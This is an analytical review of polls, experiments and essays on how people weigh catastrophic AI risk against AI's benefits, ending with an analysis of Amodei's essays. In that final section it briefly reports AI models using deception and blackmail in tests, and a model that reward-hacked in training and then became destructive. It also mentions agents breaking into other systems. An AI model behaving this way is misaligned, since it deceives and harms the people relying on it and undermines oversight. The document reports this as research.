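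The other was to explain why the precautions worked. Exposure falls steeply with distance, and a person's own phone accounts for more of it than the masts do. Compared with people who read the ordinary precautionary message, those who read this explanation thought that using a phone without precautions was more dangerous. They may have concluded that if moving the phone away helps so much, holding it close must be risky.

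There are other exceptions. In one study, brochures about electromagnetic fields raised concern whether or not they mentioned precautions, so any information about a little-known hazard may be enough to worry people. Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues tested whether precautionary advice could make people feel ill (*Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, 2018). They gave 137 people in Germany safety information about wireless internet, added official precautions for about half, and then sat everyone in front of a fake router. Those who had read the precautions reported no more symptoms than the rest.

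The evidence suggests that precautions can increase concern among some people, but that the effect is small or absent in a broader sample. These studies provide little evidence that precautions calm people.

### Balanced information on nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. In polls during the 2000s, few people knew much about it, but those who did were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some commentators inferred that support would grow as more people learned about it, an idea researchers call the familiarity hypothesis. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested it in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008).

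*Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, from the Cultural Cognition Project, compared people who received no information about nanotechnology with people who read balanced information about its risks and benefits. About 1,850 people took part. The researchers also measured participants' values. Individualists want society to leave people to look after themselves, while communitarians give more weight to the needs of the group. People with hierarchical values accept differences of rank that egalitarians want to reduce.

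People reacted differently to the same information about nanotechnology depending on their values. Compared with similar people who had read nothing, those with individualistic and hierarchical values became more likely to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, while those with communitarian and egalitarian values became more likely to think the opposite. People who already knew about nanotechnology and viewed it favourably were also disproportionately individualistic and hierarchical. As Kahan explains in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), people who are enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about new kinds before others do. Their enthusiasm may have led to their knowledge, rather than the other way round.

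Kahan and colleagues explain the split with a theory called cultural cognition, which holds that people judge risks in ways that fit their values. Someone who blames industry for inequality and pollution will readily believe that a new industrial product is dangerous, while someone who admires commerce will be slower to believe it, because accepting the danger would give them a reason to restrict business.

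Critics of the theory object that its questionnaires ask about matters such as equality and government interference, so the "values" may be little more than political opinions. In that case, the theory partly explains one political opinion by another. Kahan and colleagues also could not randomly assign values as they did the information, so something that goes along with the values, such as trust in business, may have caused the split.

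People do not always divide in this way. The CDC's new wording had a similar effect on Americans regardless of party. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's earlier beliefs about a topic affected how much they trusted a number, but not how they reacted to uncertainty about it. One possible explanation is that each of those texts conveyed a single message. A balanced text lets readers choose which half to take seriously, so their values have more influence.

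Bingaman and colleagues found that reading praise of AI together with a warning about it left average support almost unchanged. The combination may have had little effect on anyone, or it may have raised support among some people and lowered it among others. Researchers would have to compare people with different values to find out which.

### How far the results apply to catastrophe

Kerr and colleagues' nuclear experiment is probably the closest comparison with a catastrophic risk, because individuals can't opt out of either risk. A person who is worried about a vaccine can usually refuse it. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that vaccination carries small, well-defined risks to the individual, and that some countries require informed consent. A worried phone user can wear a headset. But people can't protect themselves from an AI catastrophe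 by not using chatbots, or from a nuclear accident by not using electricity. They can only support or oppose what others build. The people who read about the nuclear plant's drawbacks were more trusting but less supportive than those who read only the case for it, and someone who speaks candidly about AI might reasonably expect the same result. This was a single experiment, however, and the drawbacks did not include human extinction.

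Support does not necessarily fall in proportion to the harm described. The vaccine studies dealt with side effects, and the phone studies with an illness that might not exist. These are much smaller dangers than human extinction, yet in the AI experiments a sentence about the end of humanity had no detectable effect on support, while a longer article mostly about everyday harms lowered it. The vaccine and phone studies are therefore a better guide to the direction of a change in support than to its size.

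Familiarity made many people more willing to accept COVID-19 vaccines. *Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake* (Joi, 2026) reports on research that followed 1.1 million people. Many who had hesitated because the vaccines were new, or because they doubted their safety or effectiveness, got vaccinated as evidence accumulated. Experience with AI can't settle fears of catastrophe in the same way. Millions of safe doses are strong evidence that the next dose of the same vaccine will be safe, but years of harmless chatbots are much weaker evidence about a more capable system that nobody has yet built. People may still become less afraid as they get used to AI, but that would be little evidence that the risk is low.

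The vaccine, phone and nuclear messages also came from public authorities or unnamed sources, not from a company that listeners might suspect of advertising how powerful its product is.

Safeguards are the hardest part of the comparison. The officials in the phone studies said that existing limits were adequate and then mentioned further precautions, which invited suspicion. A speaker who holds the combined position has already said that the danger is serious, so a call for inspections doesn't contradict a promise of safety and probably reveals less about the risk. But that speaker has to explain why anyone should build something so dangerous before the safeguards are ready. A vaccine has usually passed clinical trials before the public hears about its side effects, whereas some of the safeguards proposed for frontier AI don't exist yet.

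Boehmert and colleagues (2016) asked people separately how dangerous mobile phones were with and without precautions, which is a useful way to measure the effect of safeguards. A single question about danger mixes these two judgments, because some people may assume the precautions are in place and others may not. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience only about a future in which AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. If they had also asked about a future with outside inspectors and enforced limits, they could have distinguished people who think AI is dangerous whatever anyone does from people who think safeguards could make it acceptable.

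## Surveys of the public and of AI researchers

Many Americans seem to worry about AI but still want its development to continue. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September 2026, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Pollsters rarely publish how the same people answered both kinds of question, but these totals mean that at most 30% of adults could have both been concerned and wanted companies to stop.

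### How many people hold both views

Of Quinnipiac's respondents, 30% chose "stop", 47% wanted companies to slow down until someone could evaluate safety, 14% wanted them to keep the current pace and 5% wanted them to move faster. Development continues under the last three answers, which total 66%. If 73% of people are concerned about survival and 66% want development to continue, between 39% and 66% hold both views.

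The true figure is probably in the lower part of that range. If concerned people had the same views on the pace of development as everyone else, 66% of them would want it to continue, or 48% of all adults. But concerned people are presumably more likely to want it to stop, which would bring the figure below 48%.

But someone who is "somewhat concerned" may think the danger is remote. Applying the same arithmetic to the 38% who were very concerned shows that as few as 4% of all adults could both be very concerned and want development to continue.

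Another September poll allows a similar calculation. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked what the US government's priorities for AI should be. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about half said the same of promoting innovation, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

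| Poll | Worry | Support | Smallest overlap | Overlap if the answers are unrelated | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 73% very or somewhat concerned about human survival | 66% want development to continue | 39% | 48% | 66% |
| Quinnipiac | 38% very concerned about human survival | 66% want development to continue | 4% | 25% | 38% |
| AP-NORC | About 80% rate human control highly important | About 50% rate innovation highly important | 30% | 40% | 50% |

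In the AP-NORC poll, the share of people who call both goals important may well be above 40%, because people who call one goal important often call the next one important too. But the two goals are imperfect measures of whether someone both acknowledges catastrophic risk and supports innovation. A person can want AI kept under human control without expecting a catastrophe, or want innovation without thinking the government should promote it.

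*Will AI harm humans?*, which reports a poll by CBS News and the polling company YouGov, also describes Americans as optimistic about the scientific advances AI could bring, although pessimism about AI outweighed optimism overall. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But 87% chose an answer under which development continues, so more than a third of adults must have been worried and still wanted companies to keep developing AI. They may have had in mind harm far smaller than a catastrophe.

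All these estimates could be too low or too high. Quinnipiac's "stop" lasts only until someone can evaluate safety, so some of the 30% who chose it may want the work to resume afterwards. They could hold the combined position without being counted in the 66%. On the other hand, some people who chose "slow down" may not support AI and may simply have thought that nobody could stop it. A Minnesota truck driver, who feared that self-driving trucks would take his job, told the Associated Press: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

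Questions about whether AI should be built at all are a closer measure of approval in principle. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. Fewer, 35.6%, agreed that not creating AI would be irresponsible, given what it could do. Many people therefore reject a moral ban on AI without agreeing that there is a duty to build it.

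### Why polls on the pace of AI disagree

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the wording of five national polls from 2026. Depending on the poll, 55% to 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll | People | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The pace at which the use of AI is moving | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
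| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | What US companies should do about developing powerful AI systems | 30% stop and 47% slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", 14% keep the current pace, 5% move faster |
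| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | The pace at which AI technology in the US is developing | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | The pace at which AI is advancing | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

The gap between the CBS and Quinnipiac polls is the most striking, because both offered four similar choices. Quinnipiac found 18 points more support for stopping and 23 points less for the current pace. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because the margin of error on a difference between the two polls is at most about 4 points, based only on the pollsters' published margins.

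Quinnipiac's extra clause, "until their safety can be evaluated," is an obvious possible explanation. It gives a reason for the halt and presents it as temporary. It also implies that nobody has evaluated the systems properly yet. A person who would reject an open-ended halt could easily accept one on those terms.

But the polls differed in other ways too. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", while CBS asked about AI research and development in general, which includes much harmless software. CBS finished polling six days before Quinnipiac started, at a time when AI was constantly in the news. YouGov surveys people who have signed up to its online panel, whereas Quinnipiac calls randomly selected phone numbers, and some people answer differently when speaking to an interviewer. Earlier questions can also affect later answers. Someone who has just considered whether AI threatens human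 survival may be more willing to stop it.

To isolate the effect of the clause, a pollster would have to randomly split one sample in half and show each half a different version. If the gap in support for stopping shrank from 18 points to 5, most of the difference between the two polls must have come from something other than the clause.

AP-NORC's 64% is also compatible with CBS's 55%, because someone could think that AI is developing too fast but oppose a slowdown by American companies for fear that China would take the lead. The rise from 59% in Fox's January poll to 71% in YouGov's October poll does not establish a trend, because Fox asked about the use of AI and YouGov about its advance. Someone who disliked chatbots in schools but welcomed medical research might answer the two questions differently.

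Campaign groups tend to report the largest majorities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development later, or approved of anything that sounded cautious. Common Dreams reports a September 2026 poll by the progressive group Data for Progress in which more than two-thirds of voters backed pausing until guardrails existed, and a similar share backed banning superintelligence.

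The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 poll that asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed or disagreed with statements about AI. Some 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that it can be controlled, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. This format usually inflates support because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, especially on subjects they have thought little about. The pollster could check for this by asking half the sample whether they agree that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans as soon as they can.

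Agreement can also be too widespread to be informative. Gallup found in 2025 that 97% of Americans thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules. A group that large includes enthusiasts, people who want AI banned and almost everyone in between.

Ranking questions have the opposite weakness, since they can hide support for the lower-ranked goal. In a Fox News poll in May 2026, voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. AP-NORC let people rate both kinds of goal as highly important, and many evidently did. Someone who acknowledges catastrophic risk and supports innovation could sincerely answer both polls this way.

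### Optimists who want rules and users who worry

The Annenberg Public Policy Center published survey results showing how Americans' views on AI regulation varied with the impact they expected AI to have. Among those who expected a very negative impact, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 57% of those who expected equal good and harm. Among the few who expected a very positive impact, 43% said it had done too little and 53% thought regulation was about right.

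Pessimism about AI is clearly correlated with wanting more regulation, but many people who aren't pessimistic also want more. The table can't show whether one opinion causes the other, and distrust of large companies could cause both. Because the question was about AI's overall impact, someone who expected great benefits and a small chance of disaster might have chosen any of the answers.

Worry is also common among people who use AI every day. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 48% of daily users were worried about it in August 2026. These worried users behave like people who hold the combined position, but some may use AI because an employer requires it. Willingness to use a technology is a poor guide to whether someone wants it developed further, as in the invented case of the pharmacist Ines and her nephew.

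A higher opinion of AI's abilities doesn't seem to bring more support either. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, Americans became less likely to think AI performed worse than people at several tasks, including giving financial advice and driving, where the share fell seven points. Yet attitudes to AI became less favorable in 2026 after two years of improvement. One possible reason is that a more capable AI seems both more useful and more threatening, but Gallup's totals can't show whether the people who changed their view of its abilities were the ones whose attitudes worsened.

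The best test would be to ask people to estimate both the chance of catastrophe and the benefits, ask what pace of development they prefer, and then compare people who differ on only one of the two estimates. If two groups expected the same benefits but one put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 20%, any difference in preferred pace would be easier to attribute to their risk estimates. The groups might still differ in ways the survey hadn't measured.

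### Differences between parties and countries

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want AI slowed down, but the gap almost disappears on some questions about safety.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies should slow down or stop (CBS News/YouGov, September 2026) | 68% | 41% | 27 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (The Economist/YouGov, October 2026) | 82% | 59% | 23 |
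| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The use of AI is moving too quickly (Fox News, January 2026) | 64% | 54% | 10 |
| The most powerful systems need an off switch (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| AI needs strict regulation (Rutgers, August 2026) | 62% | 57% | 5 |

In three of the four polls on the pace of AI, a majority of Republicans thought it was moving too fast. The exception was the CBS poll, which asked what American companies should do. International rivalry may partly explain the difference. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control of AI, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Republicans placed more importance on competition with other countries, while Democrats placed more on limiting environmental harm.

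Republican reluctance to slow down fits the argument that a rival will build the technology anyway, and doesn't seem to come from a greater love of innovation or from indifference to losing control. In a May 2026 Fox poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred that it act independently.

The party gap on pace was larger in the autumn polls than in Fox's January poll. By autumn, President Trump had publicly rejected a slowdown, and partisans often adopt their leaders' views. The January and autumn questions were too different to measure any such shift, but Rutgers asked about confidence in AI over a longer period. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to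 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed, at 46%. The change of president in January 2025 is a more likely explanation than the technology itself, which would not obviously reassure Republicans and alarm Democrats by similar amounts.

In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about AI's pace than people aged 60 or over. Younger adults use AI more, so this is further evidence that familiarity alone doesn't make people comfortable with a technology.

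American results may not apply elsewhere. In the Pew Research Center's 25-country survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Pew asked about feelings towards everyday AI, so its figures can't show whether South Koreans think a catastrophe less likely or are more willing to live with the risk. Some of the difference may come from translation, since "concerned" can sound stronger in one language than in another.

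### Who should set the conditions

People who acknowledge catastrophic risk and still support innovation usually attach conditions to their support, and somebody has to enforce those conditions. Few Americans would leave that to the companies. Quinnipiac found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, technology companies ranked fourth among the bodies people wanted to make decisions about developing very advanced AI, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

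Gallup found more willingness to give industry a role. In its 2025 survey, 54% wanted the government to make rules for AI companies, 53% wanted companies to work together on a shared set, and only 16% thought each company should make its own. A larger share, 72%, wanted independent experts to run safety tests. People seem to object much more to companies judging themselves than to companies helping to set the rules.

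Public trust in the government on AI is also low. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. A voter might support continuing AI development under strict rules but oppose continuing now because they don't believe anyone will enforce those rules. If pollsters asked only whether development should continue, they would count that voter as an opponent.

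### Costs and conviction

In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The question was better than many because it mentioned a downside. But "slows down" could mean a month or a decade, and respondents didn't have to give anything up.

Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll that gave voters a more specific reason to favor speed. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. Two in ten is far more than the 5% who told Quinnipiac that companies should move faster. Mentioning China may have made speed more attractive, but the difference may also reflect the format, since voters had only two options and could not choose the current pace.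 They also could not say that careful development might be the better way to beat China.

A harder question would state what people would lose. A pollster could ask whether they would accept a two-year delay in new cancer drugs to halve a 10% risk of catastrophe, and randomly vary the length of the delay and the size of the risk. The answers would show roughly how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk. The sacrifice would still be hypothetical, and a patient waiting for one of those drugs might decide differently.

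Polls also record firm and casual opinions in the same way. Someone who has never thought about AI and extinction can answer "very concerned" as easily as someone who has worried about it for years. Questions about intensity help a little. Of the 91% who told Quinnipiac that guardrails for AI were important, most chose "very important", but choosing the stronger answer takes no more effort. Better signs of conviction would be whether the issue would change someone's vote, or whether they would keep their opinion after hearing the best argument against it.

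Stable totals don't prove that people hold firm views either. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The March poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also found more concern than excitement. Between the two polls, several AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and Amodei called for a slowdown. These events may have had no effect on expectations about daily life, or they may have pushed some people in each direction. In the Rutgers survey, the parties reversed positions while overall confidence stayed at 46%. To tell whether opposing shifts cancelled out, pollsters would have to question the same people again instead of a new sample each time.

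### What AI researchers expect and want

The best evidence that AI researchers see both grave danger and great promise comes from late 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

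The pessimists had mixed views too, and 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Because these figures come from individuals' answers to the same question, they are much stronger evidence of mixed views than two separate poll results would be. But they measure expectations, and a researcher who expects AI to turn out well may still want it to move more slowly. The respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

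Wording also affected experts' answers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The effect was much larger for forecasts of progress. Their combined estimate gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116, though the two sound like much the same achievement. Since a change of wording can shift their forecasts by 69 years, they probably don't have precise probabilities of extinction in mind either.

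Half of the respondents put the chance of extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a more basic criticism, that merely asking for this probability promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. One invited expert declined to take part for that reason. If many sceptics did the same, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole. However, the question didn't force anyone to express concern, since a researcher who thought the idea absurd could have answered zero.

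In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, and only 3% gave priority to existential risk. This doesn't contradict the earlier AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The open question measured which danger came to mind first, whereas AI Impacts measured how likely respondents thought a particular danger was. Citing only one of these results can make researchers seem either terrified or unconcerned.

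Tech Brew (2025) reported on what appears to be an earlier release from the same survey. Four in ten researchers rejected the idea that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, 29% accepted it, and the rest presumably took neither side. Those who rejected it may want the current pace, a slower one or no development at all, so they do not necessarily oppose AI. The survey team argued that a few powerful people drown out the wide range of views among researchers.

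Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* They fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Even so, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

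Learning the arguments may have made people worried. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, just as people who liked technology were the first to learn about nanotechnology. The sample of 111 is also small, and experts interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That result would be important if the sample represented the field. Researchers may have become more cautious since 2023, but comparing this survey with the 2023 figures would be evidence of that only if both surveys invited similar people and asked similar questions.

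If the response rate is low, a majority like this one may not reflect what most researchers think. Suppose 10,000 researchers receive a questionnaire, 1,500 reply and 55% of those want a slowdown. That is 825 people, or about 8% of those invited. If everyone who didn't reply also wanted a slowdown, the share would be 93%. The true share would almost certainly be well inside those limits, but a larger sample with the same response rate wouldn't narrow them. A petition such as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures from AI company employees, is even weaker evidence of what a typical employee thinks, because it doesn't record who read it and declined to sign.

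"Slowing or stopping" also groups supporters of the combined position with people who want frontier AI to stop permanently. The 55% and 77% totals in the public polls have the same problem, although CBS and Quinnipiac published the two answers separately.

### Risk against a person's own limit

Most surveys ask how likely a catastrophe is or what people want to happen, and leave readers to connect the answers. For *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, asked national security practitioners to make a comparison closer to the calculation in the formal arguments. They compared the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI with the highest probability at which they would still push on to maintain American leadership. About 61% thought the probability had reached or passed that limit.

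This way of asking combines a person's estimate of the risk with the limit that person would accept, so the answers don't show which of the two differs. A respondent's estimate could exceed their limit because they think AI is very dangerous or because they see little value in American leadership. Likewise, a rise in the 61% could mean more fear or less enthusiasm.

Respondents below their limit might hold the combined position if they think the risk is serious. Those above it apparently think the country should not push on under present conditions, though they might change their minds if regulation or better testing lowered the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) explains that the survey sought practitioners' views because what decision-makers believe about AI matters as much as what it can do. These practitioners are not a sample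 of the public or of AI researchers, and their work may make them unusually alert to both threats and foreign rivals.

Several respondents didn't expect policy to follow their judgement. One predicted that, without a clear assessment of the risks and with domestic pressure to deregulate, safety would "continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development. The survey closed before the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure they would have influenced the results.

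## How AI companies and their opponents speak about risk and progress

Polls seldom record the reasons for people's answers. Essays, speeches and petitions are better evidence of how someone who fears a catastrophe from AI justifies continuing to develop it. But the head of an AI company writes for investors, lawmakers and job applicants, so the published argument may not be the one that persuaded the writer.

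### Four narratives and a missing fifth

Fabrizio Gilardi and four co-authors described four common narratives about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024) summarises them:

- **Existential risk:** future AI could escape human control, with consequences as bad as extinction.
- **Effective accelerationism:** development should be rapid, because AI will solve global problems and the risks are minimal.
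- **Immediate risks:** deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access matter more than speculative dangers.
- **Balanced risks:** rules should deal with both existential and immediate dangers.

None of these narratives is the combined position. The "balanced" narrative weighs one kind of danger against another, not danger against benefit. Accelerationists weigh benefits against dangers, but only after judging the dangers to be small. A researcher using this list would have to classify someone who expects both cures and a risk of mass death by whichever expectation seemed more prominent. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also left out the combined position.

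People who work with AI also seem to discuss risk and progress separately. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The software placed words close together if they occurred in similar contexts. On Twitter, the five terms closest to the topic the researchers labelled "existential risk" were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Twitter users evidently wrote about paradise and destruction in similar contexts, though not necessarily in the same post.

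In the interviews, professionals who discussed the morality of AI tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, not both. Those who stressed benefits usually favoured faster development, and those who stressed risks favoured caution. Some denied there was a trade-off. One argued that an untrustworthy AI model would be hard to sell, so doing the right thing and making money went together. Another said he couldn't take words like "catastrophic" seriously and would "switch off completely", much as Witte's model of fear appeals predicts for people who see no remedy.

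This seems to conflict with the 2023 survey in which about a third of AI researchers were optimistic but also saw a real chance of disaster. But the survey asked about every outcome, while the interviewees could choose what to emphasize, so many people may hold both views and voice only one. The interviewees also included salespeople and managers, who may think differently from published researchers.

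Anthis and colleagues suggest that a complicated message loses parts as it spreads. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" can shrink to "Superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Their best-known example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has described Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings as critical in the decision to start the company, although Yudkowsky wanted AI to slow down. The researchers did not measure how often this happens, and one case can't show that warnings generally speed up AI.

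### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines where arguments about AI diverge, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technology executives. Two AI models independently broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third combined their results. The models also filled in premises that guests left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

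The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for "root" disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else. If disagreements arose at random, each kind of premise would make up about the same share of the disagreements as it does of all premises.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
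|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree that extinction is unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with time for countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks the first serious failure could be the last. On one podcast, pessimists most often argued that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Optimists most often replied that nobody has a credible way to build one soon, and some added that AI lacks the drives that animals evolved.

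These guests disagreed mostly about the chance of catastrophe, not about how much risk the benefits justify. But Koçak and colleagues studied arguments about how dangerous AI is rather than whether to build it, so differences over how much to sacrifice for safety may not have come up. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the AI models had to infer them.

The researchers discarded 40 of 9,222 pairs because the same guest had reached both the optimistic and the pessimistic conclusion about existential risk. This hints at how common mixed views are, but the 40 pairs could come from a few talkative guests or from many, and some guests may have changed their minds between episodes.

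### Amodei's case for building something dangerous

Dario Amodei has set out the combined position at greater length than most. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI's dangers. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which dealt with government, followed in June, and the two essays on pacing came out in September and November.

| Essay | Opening | Main request |
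|---|---|---|
| January | A film scene about surviving a "technological adolescence" | Limited rules, with stronger ones if the evidence of danger grows |
| June | Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* | Compulsory outside testing, and government power to block unsafe models |
| September | Diseases that AI could cure | Slower growth in AI's capabilities |
| November | His early career as a biologist | A law that includes limits on using AI to improve AI |

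Both essays on pacing begin with benefits and personal history. In September Amodei wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he had survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. These stories make concrete what people could lose if development stopped, and they show a motive other than money. Taken alone, though, his father's death is an argument against any delay, and Amodei went on to ask for one. The stories are also evidence for medical progress in general, not for AI's part in it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the benefits instead of arguing for them.

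The January essay gives far more space to danger. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to assess them as a national security adviser would. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Quartz counted 12 times and that he had first used in an essay about benefits. The image suits both the promise and the warning because both depend on the belief that AI will be extraordinarily capable, and geniuses who can cure a disease can probably also design one. A reader who doubts that AI will be so capable has reason to doubt both.

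Amodei also repeatedly rejects what he calls "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He blames sensational social media accounts for provoking a backlash against all talk of risk. Rejecting doomerism separates him from speakers whom many readers find off-putting, and it may help him get a hearing from sceptics. But the word combines how likely someone thinks doom is with how they talk about it, and the excesses of people on social media do not refute a calm estimate that the chance of an AI takeover is 80%.

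Amodei also argues against the estimate. He rejects two opposite positions. The first is that AI will do as its makers ask, so nothing can go badly wrong. He replies that AI models have already used deception and blackmail in tests, and that training them is more like growing something than building it. The second is that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power, because power is useful for almost any goal. He calls this "a vague conceptual argument" that people mistake for proof. In his company's research, models take on a range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from and don't pursue one goal single-mindedly.

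He then defends a weaker version of the pessimists' case. He thinks people can see that a highly intelligent, independent and poorly controlled system is dangerous without knowing how a disaster would happen. He calls the risk real and "measurable" and thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully, but he gives no figure for the risk in that argument. "Good odds" could mean a 1% or a 20% chance of catastrophe, so readers can't compare his estimate with the risk they would accept.

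Some of Amodei's examples describe both a failure and how it was fixed. In one experiment, researchers told Anthropic's model Claude not to cheat during training, but put it in situations where cheating worked. After cheating, Claude behaved as if it had concluded that it was bad, and became destructive in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling Claude that cheating was welcome in training because it would help them find flaws. The reader learns of an alarming fault and its remedy together, as in a refutational two-sided message. Amodei still expects many more such traps, and thinks some may become obvious only when it is too late.

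In September Amodei called Anthropic's strategy a "middle way" between two extremes. He wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Most people would prefer something in between, but the middle depends on which extremes a writer picks. If the choice were between a permanent ban and Anthropic's plan, a ten-year international halt would be the middle way. Anthropic's strategy therefore needs other reasons to support it, and the most important is in the November essay.

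There Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he thinks, the risks could become very small. This makes the danger a reason for careful people to enter AI rather than stay out of it. He is more fatalistic about whether powerful AI will arrive, and in January he described the passage to it as "inevitable".

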